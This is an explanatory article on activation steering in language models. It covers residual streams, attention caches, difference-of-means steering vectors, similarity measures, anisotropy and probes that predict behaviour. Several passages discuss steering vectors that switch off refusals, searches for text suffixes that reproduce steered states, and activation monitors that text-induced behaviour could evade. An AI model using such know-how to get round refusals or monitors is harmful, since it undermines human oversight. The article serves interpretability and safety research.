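# Does matching a language model's internal activations reproduce the behaviour that goes with them?

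## Activations, steering vectors and the question they raise

Activation steering controls a language model by changing its activations, the numbers it computes internally while it reads a prompt and writes a reply. The model's trained weights and the user's prompt stay the same. Someone with access to the model's internals adds a fixed list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to the activations partway through the computation, which changes the output. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) gave the English question "How can I improve my time management skills?" to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. With a German steering vector added, the model began its answer "Hier sind einige Tipps" ("Here are some tips") and continued in German, although the user hadn't asked for German.

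Researchers call these internal numbers *activations*. Ordinary text produces activations too. If a user finds a text input that puts the model in the same internal state as the steering vector does, or nearly the same, will the model answer in German? The answer depends largely on what "internal state" covers, and understanding that requires some knowledge of how a language model works.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

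A language model splits text into *tokens* from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and everything after that is arithmetic on vectors. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind, has a vocabulary of 256,128 entries and uses vectors of 2,304 numbers, according to its technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024).

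The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 26 of them in Gemma-2-2B. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, has two parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In their account, it does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

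Write $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the residual-stream vector at token position $i$ after layer $\ell$. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the next layer computes

$$\tilde{h}_i = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{attn}\big(h_1^{(\ell)}, \ldots, h_i^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde{h}_i + \mathrm{mlp}(\tilde{h}_i).$$

Because each step is an addition, anything that an outsider adds to $h_i^{(\ell)}$ travels on to all the layers above.

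An *activation state* is the set of residual-stream vectors at stated layers and token positions for one input. Gemma-2-2B produces one such vector per token after each of its 26 layers, so a 20-token prompt gives 520 vectors, or about 1.2 million numbers. The layers and positions need to be stated because two inputs can agree closely on one of these vectors and differ on the other 519.

### Attention and the attention cache

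Only attention moves information between token positions. At every position, a layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$. A closer match gives position $j$ a larger weight $a_{ij}$, and the weights sum to one. The layer then computes the weighted sum of the value vectors, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, applies one more linear step, and adds the result to the residual stream at $i$. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own queries. Gemma-2-2B has eight per layer.

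The model computes the vector at each position using only that position and earlier ones, so the vector at the last position of a prompt holds information about earlier tokens as well as the last one. By the upper layers, it may carry the question's topic and language, and whether the user has asked for something the model would normally refuse.

To write a reply, the model turns the top-layer vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks the most likely token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. To avoid recomputing the whole text for each new token, the model stores the keys and values it has already computed in the *attention cache*, which engineers usually call the KV cache.

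*From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management, describes two phases in the use of the cache. In the first, the model reads the whole prompt and stores a key and a value for every prompt token at every layer. In the second, it produces the reply one token at a time. At every layer, it computes a query for each new token, uses it to read the stored keys and values, and adds the new token's key and value to the cache. (In alternate layers of Gemma 2, attention reaches back only 4,096 tokens.) After a prompt of 20 tokens and a reply of 100, the cache covers 120 positions.

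The stored keys and values are computed from the residual stream. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) gives the relation as $k = W_K h$ and $v = W_V h$, where $W_K$ and $W_V$ are fixed matrices that the layer learned in training. The prompt therefore affects the reply in two ways, through the vector at the last prompt position and through the cache. The model picks the first word of the reply from that vector. For every later word, it reads the cache again, at every layer and for every prompt token the layer can attend to.

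### Template tokens

The software around a chat model usually wraps the user's text in a chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. For the earlier Gemma models, Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* lists the tokens between a question and its reply: a marker that closes the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens a new turn, the word "model" and another line break. These are the *template tokens*, and they differ from model to model. Gemma 4 has new markers, described in Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*, and the template for Alibaba's Qwen3 models also inserts an empty block for reasoning.

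Researchers have good reason to read activations at these formatting tokens. The tokens are identical for every prompt, which makes prompts of different lengths and subjects comparable. They also come after the user's last word, so attention can carry information from the whole question to them before the model has generated any of its answer. Kang and colleagues measure activations at the last of these positions.

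### How to build and add a steering vector

The usual recipe contrasts two sets of examples. In the set $D_+$ the behaviour is present, and in $D_-$ it is absent. The researcher runs every example $x$ through the model, records the residual-stream vector $h^{(\ell)}(x)$ at one layer and one token position, averages each set, and subtracts:

$$v^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h^{(\ell)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} h^{(\ell)}(x).$$

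This is the *difference-of-means* vector. If vectors had only two numbers, and the German examples averaged (3, 1) while the English ones averaged (1, 1), the steering vector would be (2, 0). Adding it would change only the first number.

Averaging over many examples tends to remove what they do not share, such as the topics of German texts about cooking and tax law. Pairing the examples helps further. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used pairs that consist of the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, so that the rest of the prompt cancels. The formula stays the same, because with complete pairs the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. However, any other consistent difference between the two sets will also end up in the vector, along with the intended behaviour.

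An "answer in German" steering vector can be made in more than one way. Kang and colleagues took 260 examples in each language from FLORES, a multilingual dataset, and recorded the activations at the last template token, when the model had just finished reading. In a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) paired German questions and their German answers with English counterparts, and recorded the activations at the second-to-last token of the answer, when the model was partway through its reply. The two resulting vectors may not point in the same direction.

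The approach depends on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the assumption that a concept such as "German" corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that moving along that direction strengthens the concept. Akar explicitly adopts it as a working assumption.

Adding the vector is the simple part. At a chosen layer $\ell$, the *injection layer*, the researcher replaces each affected residual-stream vector:

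$$h_i^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h_i^{(\ell)} + \alpha\, v^{(\ell)}.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the *steering strength*. A positive value pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative one pushes it away. At $\alpha = 0$ the model runs unchanged, and *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used this as a control. The model always chose the most likely token, so only $\alpha$ could account for a change between outputs. Strengths are not directly comparable across models. Kang and colleagues scaled all their vectors to length one but still tried strengths from 1 to 8 on two Llama models and from 10 to 80 on two Qwen models.

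The researcher must also choose the token positions at which to add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every position after the user's prompt. *From Behavior to Mechanism* adds it at every position, including the prompt. Either way, the change spreads upwards through all the layers above the injection layer, and forwards in the text because later tokens read keys and values that the vector has altered, as Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) describe in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*. Steering at one layer therefore changes a large part of the activation state.

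Steering experiments also need a standard for success. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the output language, scores whether the text is in the intended language and whether it still addresses the user's request. Steering strong enough to produce fluent German on the wrong subject would pass on language but fail on relevance.

### The inference from state to behaviour

Work on activations often leans on a short argument, usually without spelling it out:

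1. Activation state S goes with behaviour B.
2. This input produces S.
3. So the model will do B.

In the running example, S is the state of a model steered towards German, B is answering in German, and the input is text given to the model with no steering vector added.

The phrases "goes with" and "produces S" are both ambiguous, and their meanings can shift within a single argument. "Goes with" may mean that researchers have seen S and B together on many prompts, or that imposing S on the model causes B. The second claim is stronger, and supporting it requires an intervention. "Produces S" may mean that the input reproduces the state exactly or only approximately, and it may refer to the whole state or to a single vector at one layer.

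People rely on the inference for at least three purposes, one of which is prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training chat models, describes *persona vectors*, which are steering vectors for character traits. An operator can project the activation at the last prompt token onto such a vector to measure how far the activation points in that direction. The operator can then estimate how strongly the trait will show in the reply before the model starts writing it. A German vector could be used in the same way to predict the reply's language. This is useful for safety because an operator could flag a bad reply before anybody reads it.

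People also use steering to judge what users could make a model do with text. A vector that switches off a model's refusals shows that the model has a state in which it complies with harmful requests, but not that a prompt can produce that state. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, report that researchers often take steering demonstrations as evidence that safety training is brittle. They object to this inference because adding a vector requires access to the model's internals, and most users can only enter text. Akar's thesis investigates whether text can have the same effect by searching for token strings that bring a model close to the German-steered state.

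The remaining purpose is explanation. Suppose that appending a meaningless-looking string to an English question makes a model reply in German. A researcher compares activations, finds that the string has moved them towards the steered state, and concludes that the string works *because* it produces that state. This conclusion needs stronger evidence than a prediction does, because a state can reliably accompany a behaviour that something else in the computation causes. Predictions based on the state would then still be correct even though the explanation was wrong.

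### Three questions that are easily confused

Whether an exact match in activations determines the behaviour depends largely on how a transformer computes. Once we know which layers and positions match, we can trace the inputs to the rest of the computation, including the contents of the attention cache, and check whether anything else could make the two replies differ.

The architecture alone is not enough to tell whether a near match makes the behaviour likely. The layers after the match are not linear, so a small remaining difference may fade or grow, and each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Similarly, *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the effect of a fixed steering vector depends on the state it is added to and on the computation that follows. Experiments are needed to find out how close a match must be for a given behaviour,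 and how to measure that closeness.

Can the behaviour appear without matching activations? A user who wants German can write "Please answer in German." If the model then answers in German, its activations may resemble those that steering produces, or they may differ. If they differ, a monitor that checks only for the steered activations would miss the behaviour.

Confusing these questions leads to mistakes. A proof that no text reproduces a steered state exactly would not settle whether some text comes close enough, or whether users can get the behaviour some other way. If a text comes close but the model replies in English, that counts against the claim about near matches but has no bearing on the one about exact matches. Even if the model does answer in German, the closeness may not be the reason, since any German words in the text could have been enough on their own.

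## What a match must cover, and how closeness is measured

Even if a text input exactly reproduces the German-steered model's activations at one layer, the reply to that input can still differ from the steered model's reply. This depends on which token positions the match covers and on what happened in the layers below that layer.

### Equal vectors at every position

If two inputs have the same number of tokens and their residual-stream vectors after layer $\ell$ are equal at every position, their vectors after layer $\ell+1$ are equal too. Layer $\ell+1$ computes its queries, keys and values only from those vectors, with the same weights for both inputs, so attention and then the MLP make the same additions at each position for both inputs. The same argument applies to every later layer. The model computes next-token probabilities from the top layer's vector at the last position, so these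 probabilities are also the same for both inputs.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, prove this for the standard transformer design. For a prompt of $t$ tokens and any layer $\ell$,

$$p(\text{next token}) = F_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell)}, \ldots, h_t^{(\ell)}\big),$$

where $F_\ell$ depends only on the model's weights. It makes no difference how the vectors arose, so identical states lead to identical probabilities whether text or steering produced them. Their order does matter. The models in the study mark each token's place by rotating its query and key through an angle that depends on the position number, so the equal vectors must sit at the same positions.

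The team checked the result on SmolLM2-135M with two prompts, "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What language is spoken in France?". At each of the 30 layers in turn, they replaced the residual-stream vectors from the France question with those from the Australia question and let the model finish. It answered "Canberra" every time. They compared its next-token probabilities with those from the unmodified Australia question using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and equals zero only when the two are identical. The divergence was exactly zero at all 30 layers, and at all 24 layers of a second small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Although this is only one pair of prompts, the result follows from the architecture, and the experiment mainly confirms that the software has no other route for information.

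A model that always picks the most likely token will therefore begin both replies with the same word. If the model draws words at random instead, the first words may differ, but no more often than they would between two replies to the same prompt.

### Why the rest of the reply can still differ

From the second word of the reply onwards, the model also reads the attention cache, which holds keys and values computed from each layer's input. If two prompts' activations match after layer 12 of a 26-layer model, their keys and values are the same in layers 13 to 26 but can differ in layers 1 to 12. The second word of the reply depends on the keys and values in all 26 layers.

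With steering, such a difference is almost unavoidable. The steered model runs the plain English question through layers 1 to 12, then adds the vector. A text input that matches the steered activations can't have the same states in those layers, because it would then produce the unsteered activations instead. Its states there must differ, and so do the keys and values computed from them. Both replies may begin with "Hier", but when the model processes that word, its lower layers attend to different stored keys and values, so the replies can differ after that.

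Steering also tends to continue while the model writes, as in the experiments of Panickssery and colleagues, so it alters the activations directly at every new word. A text input can influence later words only through the cache and the words the model has already written.

Qasim and colleagues also show that a model can work without a cache. Each of their six models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, wrote the same 30 tokens when it reprocessed the entire text at every step. Matching the vectors after layer 12 still doesn't guarantee the same reply, because reprocessing starts from the tokens. Those vectors determine everything above layer 12, but in general they don't determine what lies below it. To guarantee the whole reply from the arithmetic alone, even with a model that always picks the most likely token and no steering during the reply, the match has to start at the bottom, with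 equal token vectors at every position, which for ordinary text means the text itself must be the same.

### When only the last position matches

Many comparisons use only the vector at the last token position, partly because two inputs often differ in length. If a user appends a *suffix*, an extra string of tokens, to a 20-token question, the new input has positions that the steered question lacks, so the vectors no longer pair up one to one. The last template token in one input still clearly corresponds to the last template token in the other.

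After the top layer, the vector at the last position is enough to determine the next token, because no attention layers follow. Matching that position's vector at any lower layer doesn't guarantee even the first word of the reply, because the layers above still bring in information from earlier positions.

A toy model with two positions, two numbers per vector and one attention head illustrates this. The head averages the vectors at the two positions with equal weights and adds the average to the vector at the last position.

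| | Earlier position | Last position | Average | Last position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Input B | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |

Before the attention head runs, A and B have identical vectors at the last position. Afterwards, the second coordinate is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If a positive second coordinate leads to German and a negative one to English, the model answers A in German and B in English. No measurement at the last position before the attention step could have distinguished A from B.

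Full-sized models have the same structure. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B, an open model with 64 layers, a numbered list of sentences followed by a question, and added a vector to every token of one sentence at one layer. The activation at the last token of the prompt is unchanged at that layer, but attention in later layers can carry the change forward to that token.

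Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*. Using Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B, they compared last-token activations on original and reworded exam questions. They also patched part of the difference between two versions into the model while leaving the rest of the prompt's computation in place. The patch's effect differed substantially from that of rewording the prompt. They conclude that the last-token vector isn't a self-contained state, because other positions and later attention can still change the result.

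### Five measures of closeness

Text rarely reproduces a target activation exactly, so experiments need to measure how close it comes. Let $h_0$ be the unsteered prompt's activation vector at one layer and position, and let $\alpha v$ be the steering shift. The target activation is then $t = h_0 + \alpha v$. Let $h$ be the vector that a candidate text produces.

*Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Researchers may compute it between $h$ and the target $t$, or between $h$ and the steering direction $v$. The *projection* is the length of $h$ along $v$, ignoring every other direction. *Squared distance* is the sum of the squared differences between the coordinates of $h$ and $t$. *Relative distance* divides the candidate's distance from the target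 by the unsteered prompt's distance, so an input as far from the target as the unsteered prompt scores 1 and an exact match scores 0.

These measures can give very different results. Suppose the unsteered prompt's vector has length 100, and steering shifts it by 10 at right angles. With suitable axes, $h_0 = (100, 0, 0)$ and $t = (100, 10, 0)$. Suppose a search then finds a text that produces nine tenths of this shift but also moves the activation by 12 in an unrelated direction, so $h = (100, 9, 12)$.

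| Measure | Formula | Unsteered prompt | Candidate text | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the target | $\dfrac{h \cdot t}{\lVert h \rVert \lVert t \rVert}$ | 0.995 | 0.993 | 1 |
| Cosine with the steering direction | $\dfrac{h \cdot v}{\lVert h \rVert \lVert v \rVert}$ | 0 | 0.089 | 0.100 |
| Projection on the steering direction | $\dfrac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$ | 0 | 9 | 10 |
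| Squared distance from the target | $\lVert h - t \rVert^2$ | 100 | 145 | 0 |
| Relative distance | $\dfrac{\lVert h - t \rVert}{\lVert h_0 - t \rVert}$ | 1 | 1.20 | 0 |

The unsteered English prompt already has a cosine of 0.995 with the German-steered target. The candidate has a lower cosine and is further from the target, at a distance of 12.04 rather than 10, although its projection onto the shift nearly matches the target's. A cosine is informative here only when compared with the unsteered baseline, because even an activation with the whole shift reversed, $(100, -10, 0)$, has a cosine of 0.98 with the target.

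Projection can also mislead. A text that produced $(100, 10, 100)$ would have exactly the right projection but be ten times as far from the target as the unsteered prompt is. Whether the candidate's stray component of 12 harms the behaviour depends on what the later layers do with that direction, which none of the five measures captures.

For that reason, it often helps to compare changes in activations instead of whole activations. The candidate's change from the unsteered prompt is $(0, 9, 12)$, which has length 15, and its cosine with the steering direction is 9/15, or 0.6. The cosine reflects both the movement of 9 along the steering direction and the larger movement of 12 at right angles to it.

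Cosine ignores length, which is partly justified because each layer rescales the residual-stream vector before using it. In the models that Qasim and colleagues study, doubling the vector leaves the rescaled version unchanged. But the layer then adds its output to the original, unscaled vector, so the same output changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. Two activations with a cosine of 1 but different lengths can therefore point in different directions in later layers.

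Length also matters for describing the target. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* gives the size of each addition as a fraction of the typical length of a residual-stream vector at that layer (0.1 in the worked example). This fraction is more informative than a raw steering strength, which partly reflects how long each model's vectors are.

### High cosines between unrelated activations

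In the worked example, the prompt's own activation makes up most of the target, so the baseline cosine is high. In real models, even unrelated texts can have very similar activations. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured this in 21 models, using sentences in ten languages. They drew 5,000 random pairs of activations at a layer and averaged the cosines. At the layers they examined, the averages ran from 0.86 in the smallest BLOOM model to 0.99 in several others, including Qwen3-8B. This is called *anisotropy*, which means that the vectors lie in a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions. At a layer where the average is 0.99, a candidate whose cosine with a German-steered state is 0.99 is only as close to that state as two random sentences are to each other on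 average.

Part of the cause is an average vector that nearly all activations share. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that in Gemma-2 the length of this average grows from 25 to 424 across the layers, and that token types in the deeper layers typically lie 0.6 to 0.7 of that length away from it. If two vectors each differ from the average by 0.65 of its length, and those differences are at right angles to the average and to each other, the cosine between the vectors is about 0.70. At the last layer of GPT-2 the difference is about 0.3 of the average's length, and the same calculation gives 0.92.

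A few oversized coordinates can have the same effect. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reviews earlier work that found single coordinates with values in the thousands in large language models. If two vectors share one coordinate of 1,000, and the rest of each vector has length 100 and points in an unrelated direction, their cosine is 0.99.

The relevant information may lie in the small remainder. Holmström and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a property from activations, to identify the language of the text. In several models, two directions accounted for 98 per cent of the variance among activations at the layer where their clustering measure peaked. Across the layers with high values on that measure, probes did no better than chance when they used only the dominant directions, but were right 96 to 99 per cent of the time when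 they used only the remaining ones. In the German example, two activations can therefore agree almost perfectly in the directions that dominate the cosine and still differ in those that distinguish German from English.

Researchers can correct for some of this. They can subtract the average activation before taking cosines, or rescale every coordinate to a similar spread. They can also report how strong the shared part is. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses two diagnostics for each layer, the average cosine of 10,000 random pairs and the ratio

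$$\frac{\big\lVert \tfrac{1}{M}\sum_i h(x_i) \big\rVert}{\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_i \lVert h(x_i) \rVert},$$

which compares the length of the average vector with the average length of the $M$ individual vectors. A value near 1 means that one shared direction dominates, and a value near 0 means that the vectors largely cancel.

Averaging over token positions makes the problem worse. Some studies average all of a text's activations into one vector and compare these vectors by cosine similarity. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) shows that in anisotropic models this similarity rises with the length of the text, regardless of content, because averaging over more tokens removes more of what is specific to each one. A suffix could therefore seem to bring an input closer to the target just because it is long.

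Subtracting a baseline doesn't always remove the shared part either. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each on examples of a different trait, such as power-seeking or honesty. For each copy, they subtracted the original model's activations at layer 31 from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the difference over 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairwise cosine similarities between the 24 resulting directions were positive, from 0.09 to 0.84, although the team had expected some of the traits to be opposites.

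Most of that agreement came from one common axis, which accounted for about 52 per cent of each direction's length and seemed to reflect fine-tuning itself. On its own, an axis of that size would give any two directions a cosine of about 0.27, the square of 0.52. Once Hunter and colleagues removed it, the supposedly opposite traits were no more opposed than random pairs. The finding comes from a single base model and an early version of their dataset, though layers 18 and 27 gave consistent results. Text inputs could well share a common axis too. If every nonsense suffix moves a model's activations in a "this is nonsense" direction, two suffixes will look alike for that reason alone. Cosines reported for backdoor triggers, tokens that switch on a behaviour learned in training, also need to be checked for a common axis.

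### How far activations can move before the output changes

A near match leaves some difference, and its importance depends on how the layers above respond to it. The response is often far from proportional. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the last-position activations $A$ and $B$ of two prompts after the first layer. They replaced the first prompt's activation with a mixture,

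$$A + \lambda (B - A),$$

raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in small steps, and measured how far the final-layer state moved from its original value. With the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output of Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed at first. It then jumped and levelled off again near the second prompt's output. For prompts with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was close to linear.

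The pattern also appeared in 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books. The jumps became sharper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and as training progressed. Untrained models showed almost straight lines. Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas *stable regions*. Other researchers call them *activation plateaus*, and a follow-up post with that title points out that they may affect steering too.

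A text at a relative distance of 0.4 may therefore produce nearly all of the effect if the boundary between English and German lies halfway along the path, or almost none if it lies at 70 per cent. The distance doesn't mean that the text produces 60 per cent of the effect. These experiments changed a single vector and looked at the next-token state, so they don't show where the boundary lies for a whole reply in German. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but named Gemma as an exception.

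Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, did find plateaus in one Gemma model, Gemma-2-9B, and in five models from other families. They rotated the activation towards a chosen direction and kept its length constant, so that only the angle varied. For a rotation by angle $\theta$ towards a unit vector $d$ at right angles to the activation $a$, the new activation is

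$$a(\theta) = \cos\theta \; a + \sin\theta \,\lVert a \rVert\, d.$$

They usually made the change at layer 2 and measured its effect at the second-to-last layer. Small rotations had little effect. The angle needed for the effect to pass a set threshold depended on the direction. When they measured the effect by KL divergence, it was up to about 70 times as large in the most sensitive direction as in the least sensitive one.

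They also compared difference-of-means vectors for languages, gender, wealth and other concepts with mixtures of two such vectors. The model was more sensitive to the pure directions. By their fitted formula, activations had to move roughly 5 per cent further along an even mixture of two concepts, to which the model was equally sensitive, to change the output as much. There was no such difference for random directions. The effect was small, but it appeared in all six models and in every variation of the set-up.

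In one of their steering examples, a rotation of 30 degrees (a cosine of 0.87) towards a poverty direction made Gemma-2-9B continue a neutral sentence opening with a story about a man who couldn't afford food. The shift in the worked example above is a rotation of less than 6 degrees. Whether that is enough to produce German depends on the model, the layer and the direction, so no single cosine can serve as a general threshold for a match.

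Distance has the same weakness. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes an experiment by Gurnee (2024) that replaced an activation with a version rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs activations from a limited set of learned parts. The rebuilt version changed the model's next-token probabilities more than a random vector at the same distance from the original did. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) likewise reports that, from layer 3 onwards, small steps along the difference between two real activations changed outputs more than steps in random directions did.

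A step from one real activation towards another adds part of the second and subtracts part of the first. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) separated these two effects and found that steps that subtracted the original activation changed the output more than steps of equal length that didn't. That subtraction may explain some of the apparent sensitivity to "real" directions in earlier work. Heimersheim, who worked on both the earlier work and the correction, has since used the rotation method with the stricter controls described above.

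Size can't settle the matter, as a second candidate in the worked example shows. At $(100, 9, -12)$, it ties with the first on every measure in the table, but if the model's output depends on the third coordinate, the two candidates push it in opposite directions. Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this point and then test whether it matters in practice. They took reworded questions that Qwen3-32B answered wrongly although it had answered the originals correctly. At the last token, they shifted the output of one attention layer along the difference between the original and the reworded question. This restored the correct answer in 13 of 27 cases, while random shifts of the same size restored it in none of 108 attempts. An earlier version of the test had shown no clear benefit across all the questions, so the team fixed a revised rule before running it on 250 new questions.

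The effective direction also varied with the input. Across four orderings of the answer options, 28 of the 32 affected rewordings caused an error in only one ordering, and none did so in all four. A direction that matters for one prompt may therefore matter little for another, even on the same task.

The size of the correct answer's original lead also made a large difference. Hu and colleagues predicted which rewordings would cause errors by combining three quantities: the correct answer's lead on the original question, the distance between the two activations, and the factor by which that distance grew over a few upper layers. Given one rewording that caused an error and one that didn't, the combined score identified the harmful one about 95 per cent of the time in Qwen3-32B. In a separate analysis, the lead alone identified it 87 per cent of the time. The same displacement is more likely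 to change an answer that had only a small lead. By analogy, an English question that already mentions Berlin might need a smaller push towards a German reply than one about time management.

### What a report of a "high match" should state

The baseline matters most, because a cosine of 0.99 can mean a near-perfect reproduction or no progress at all. The report should give the same measure for the unsteered prompt and for unrelated inputs of the same length. For a suffix found by search, the natural comparison is with random suffixes. Holmström and colleagues recommend publishing any similarity score with the average cosine of random pairs and the number of directions that account for most of the variance.

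The report should also name the layer and token positions and, if there were several, explain how the researchers combined them. A match at every position of one layer guarantees the same next-token probabilities, but a match at only the last position of a layer below the top does not. The report should give the exact formula for the measure, including anything the researchers subtracted or rescaled first. "Cosine similarity with the steering vector" could refer to the whole activation or only to its change, and in the worked example these give 0.089 and 0.6 for the same text.

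An adequate statement, with invented numbers, might read: "After layer 14, at the last template token, the prompt with the suffix was 0.4 times as far from the steered activation as the unsteered prompt was; with 100 random suffixes of the same length, this ratio ranged from 0.9 to 1.3." A reader could tell from this that the search had made progress at that layer and position. Checking whether the model answers in German still requires running it and reading the reply.

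## How well activations predict behaviour on ordinary prompts

Activations recorded around the start of a reply predict a good deal about the reply when the prompt is ordinary, meaning that nobody searched for it to produce a particular activation reading. The evidence covers only a few behaviours and comes mostly from small models. It is stronger evidence that activations predict behaviour than that they explain it.

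### A reading taken before the reply begins

*From Behavior to Mechanism* tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer open model, on 100 requests for slightly misjudged writing, such as a message with an unkind premise. In 42 cases, a panel of language models judged that Llama had asked a clarifying question instead of answering. The study recorded the residual-stream vector at the last prompt token, before Llama wrote anything, and trained a probe at every fourth layer to tell those 42 prompts from the other 58.

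Each vector has 8,192 numbers, so a probe can fit 100 examples perfectly even if their labels are meaningless. The study therefore scored each probe only on prompts left out of its training, and repeated the whole procedure 200 times with shuffled labels. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on the two groups. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 0.63 at the bottom layer and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. From layer 16 upwards, it scored higher than all 200 shuffled runs.

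A control experiment shows that much of that accuracy comes from information in the prompt. The study trained the same kind of probe on activations from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a far smaller model that had written none of the replies, and the probe still predicted the large model's behaviour with a balanced accuracy of 0.72. Vague requests, for example, tend to get clarifying questions, and any competent model's activations reflect that a request is vague. About three fifths of the large-model probe's improvement over guessing was therefore available from the prompt alone. The rest may reflect something specific to the large model, or just a more detailed representation of the same prompt.

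Persona-vector projections, which an operator can use to estimate how strongly a trait will show in a reply, need a similar check. Suppose a researcher pools prompts that tell the model to flatter the user with prompts that forbid it. The projection could correlate almost perfectly with flattery by separating the two groups, even if it were unrelated to flattery within each group. An operator who already knows the instructions would learn nothing from it, so the correlation within each group is more useful.

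*From Behavior to Mechanism* also tested whether the activations cause the behaviour. The test used a difference-of-means vector at layer 40, computed from half of the prompts, scaled to length one, and added to the model's activations while it answered the other 50.

| Steering strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a clarifying question | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

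The paper's headline range of 0 to 86 per cent spans the two extremes of this table. The strongest positive push roughly doubled the rate compared with the unsteered model. That push was very large relative to a typical residual-stream vector at that layer, which has a length of 12.1. A shift of 12 at right angles to such a vector would turn it by about 45 degrees. A positive push a quarter as strong raised the rate by only ten percentage points, while a negative push of the same size lowered it by 24.

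Deleting the component along this direction at all 80 layers also had a clear effect, reducing the number of replies with clarifying questions from 21 of 50 to 9. When the study swapped the two halves of the data and built a new vector, deletion reduced the count from 23 to 5. Deleting a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23, although it changed the wording of most replies. Much of the behaviour therefore depends on the direction that separates the prompts. This is the best evidence here for linking an activation to a reply, but it concerns one behaviour in one model, and the study did not test whether text could move activations along this direction as steering did.

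### Predicting whether steering will succeed

Steering a model into a particular internal state often doesn't determine its reply. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.42 million steered replies from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. They used 150 target concepts, from emojis to the persona of a caring peer, 50 prompts, and many steering strengths. A language model labelled each reply as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the reply no longer addresses the prompt coherently). Its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels.

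Averaged over all strengths, only 11 to 23 per cent of the attempts succeeded, depending on the model and how the team built the vector. The success rate was highest at intermediate strengths, because weaker steering had too little effect and stronger steering had too much. Some concepts worked over a wide range of strengths, but for others a small increase was enough to go from no effect to incoherent text. The right strength also varied between prompts, though less than between concepts.

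Fan and colleagues then tried to predict the outcome without generating the whole reply. They let the steered model write up to six tokens, ran the same tokens through the unsteered model, and compared the two sets of activations at several layers. A classifier made of decision trees used these comparisons, along with the strength and length of the steering vector, to make the prediction.

With difference-of-means vectors, the classifier reached a macro-F1 score of about 0.8 on concepts it had seen in training and about 0.7 on 30 concepts it hadn't. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each outcome equal weight. Random guessing among three outcomes would score no more than about 0.33. The first two tokens supplied over 75 per cent of the information the classifier used, and the direction the activations had moved mattered more than the distance.

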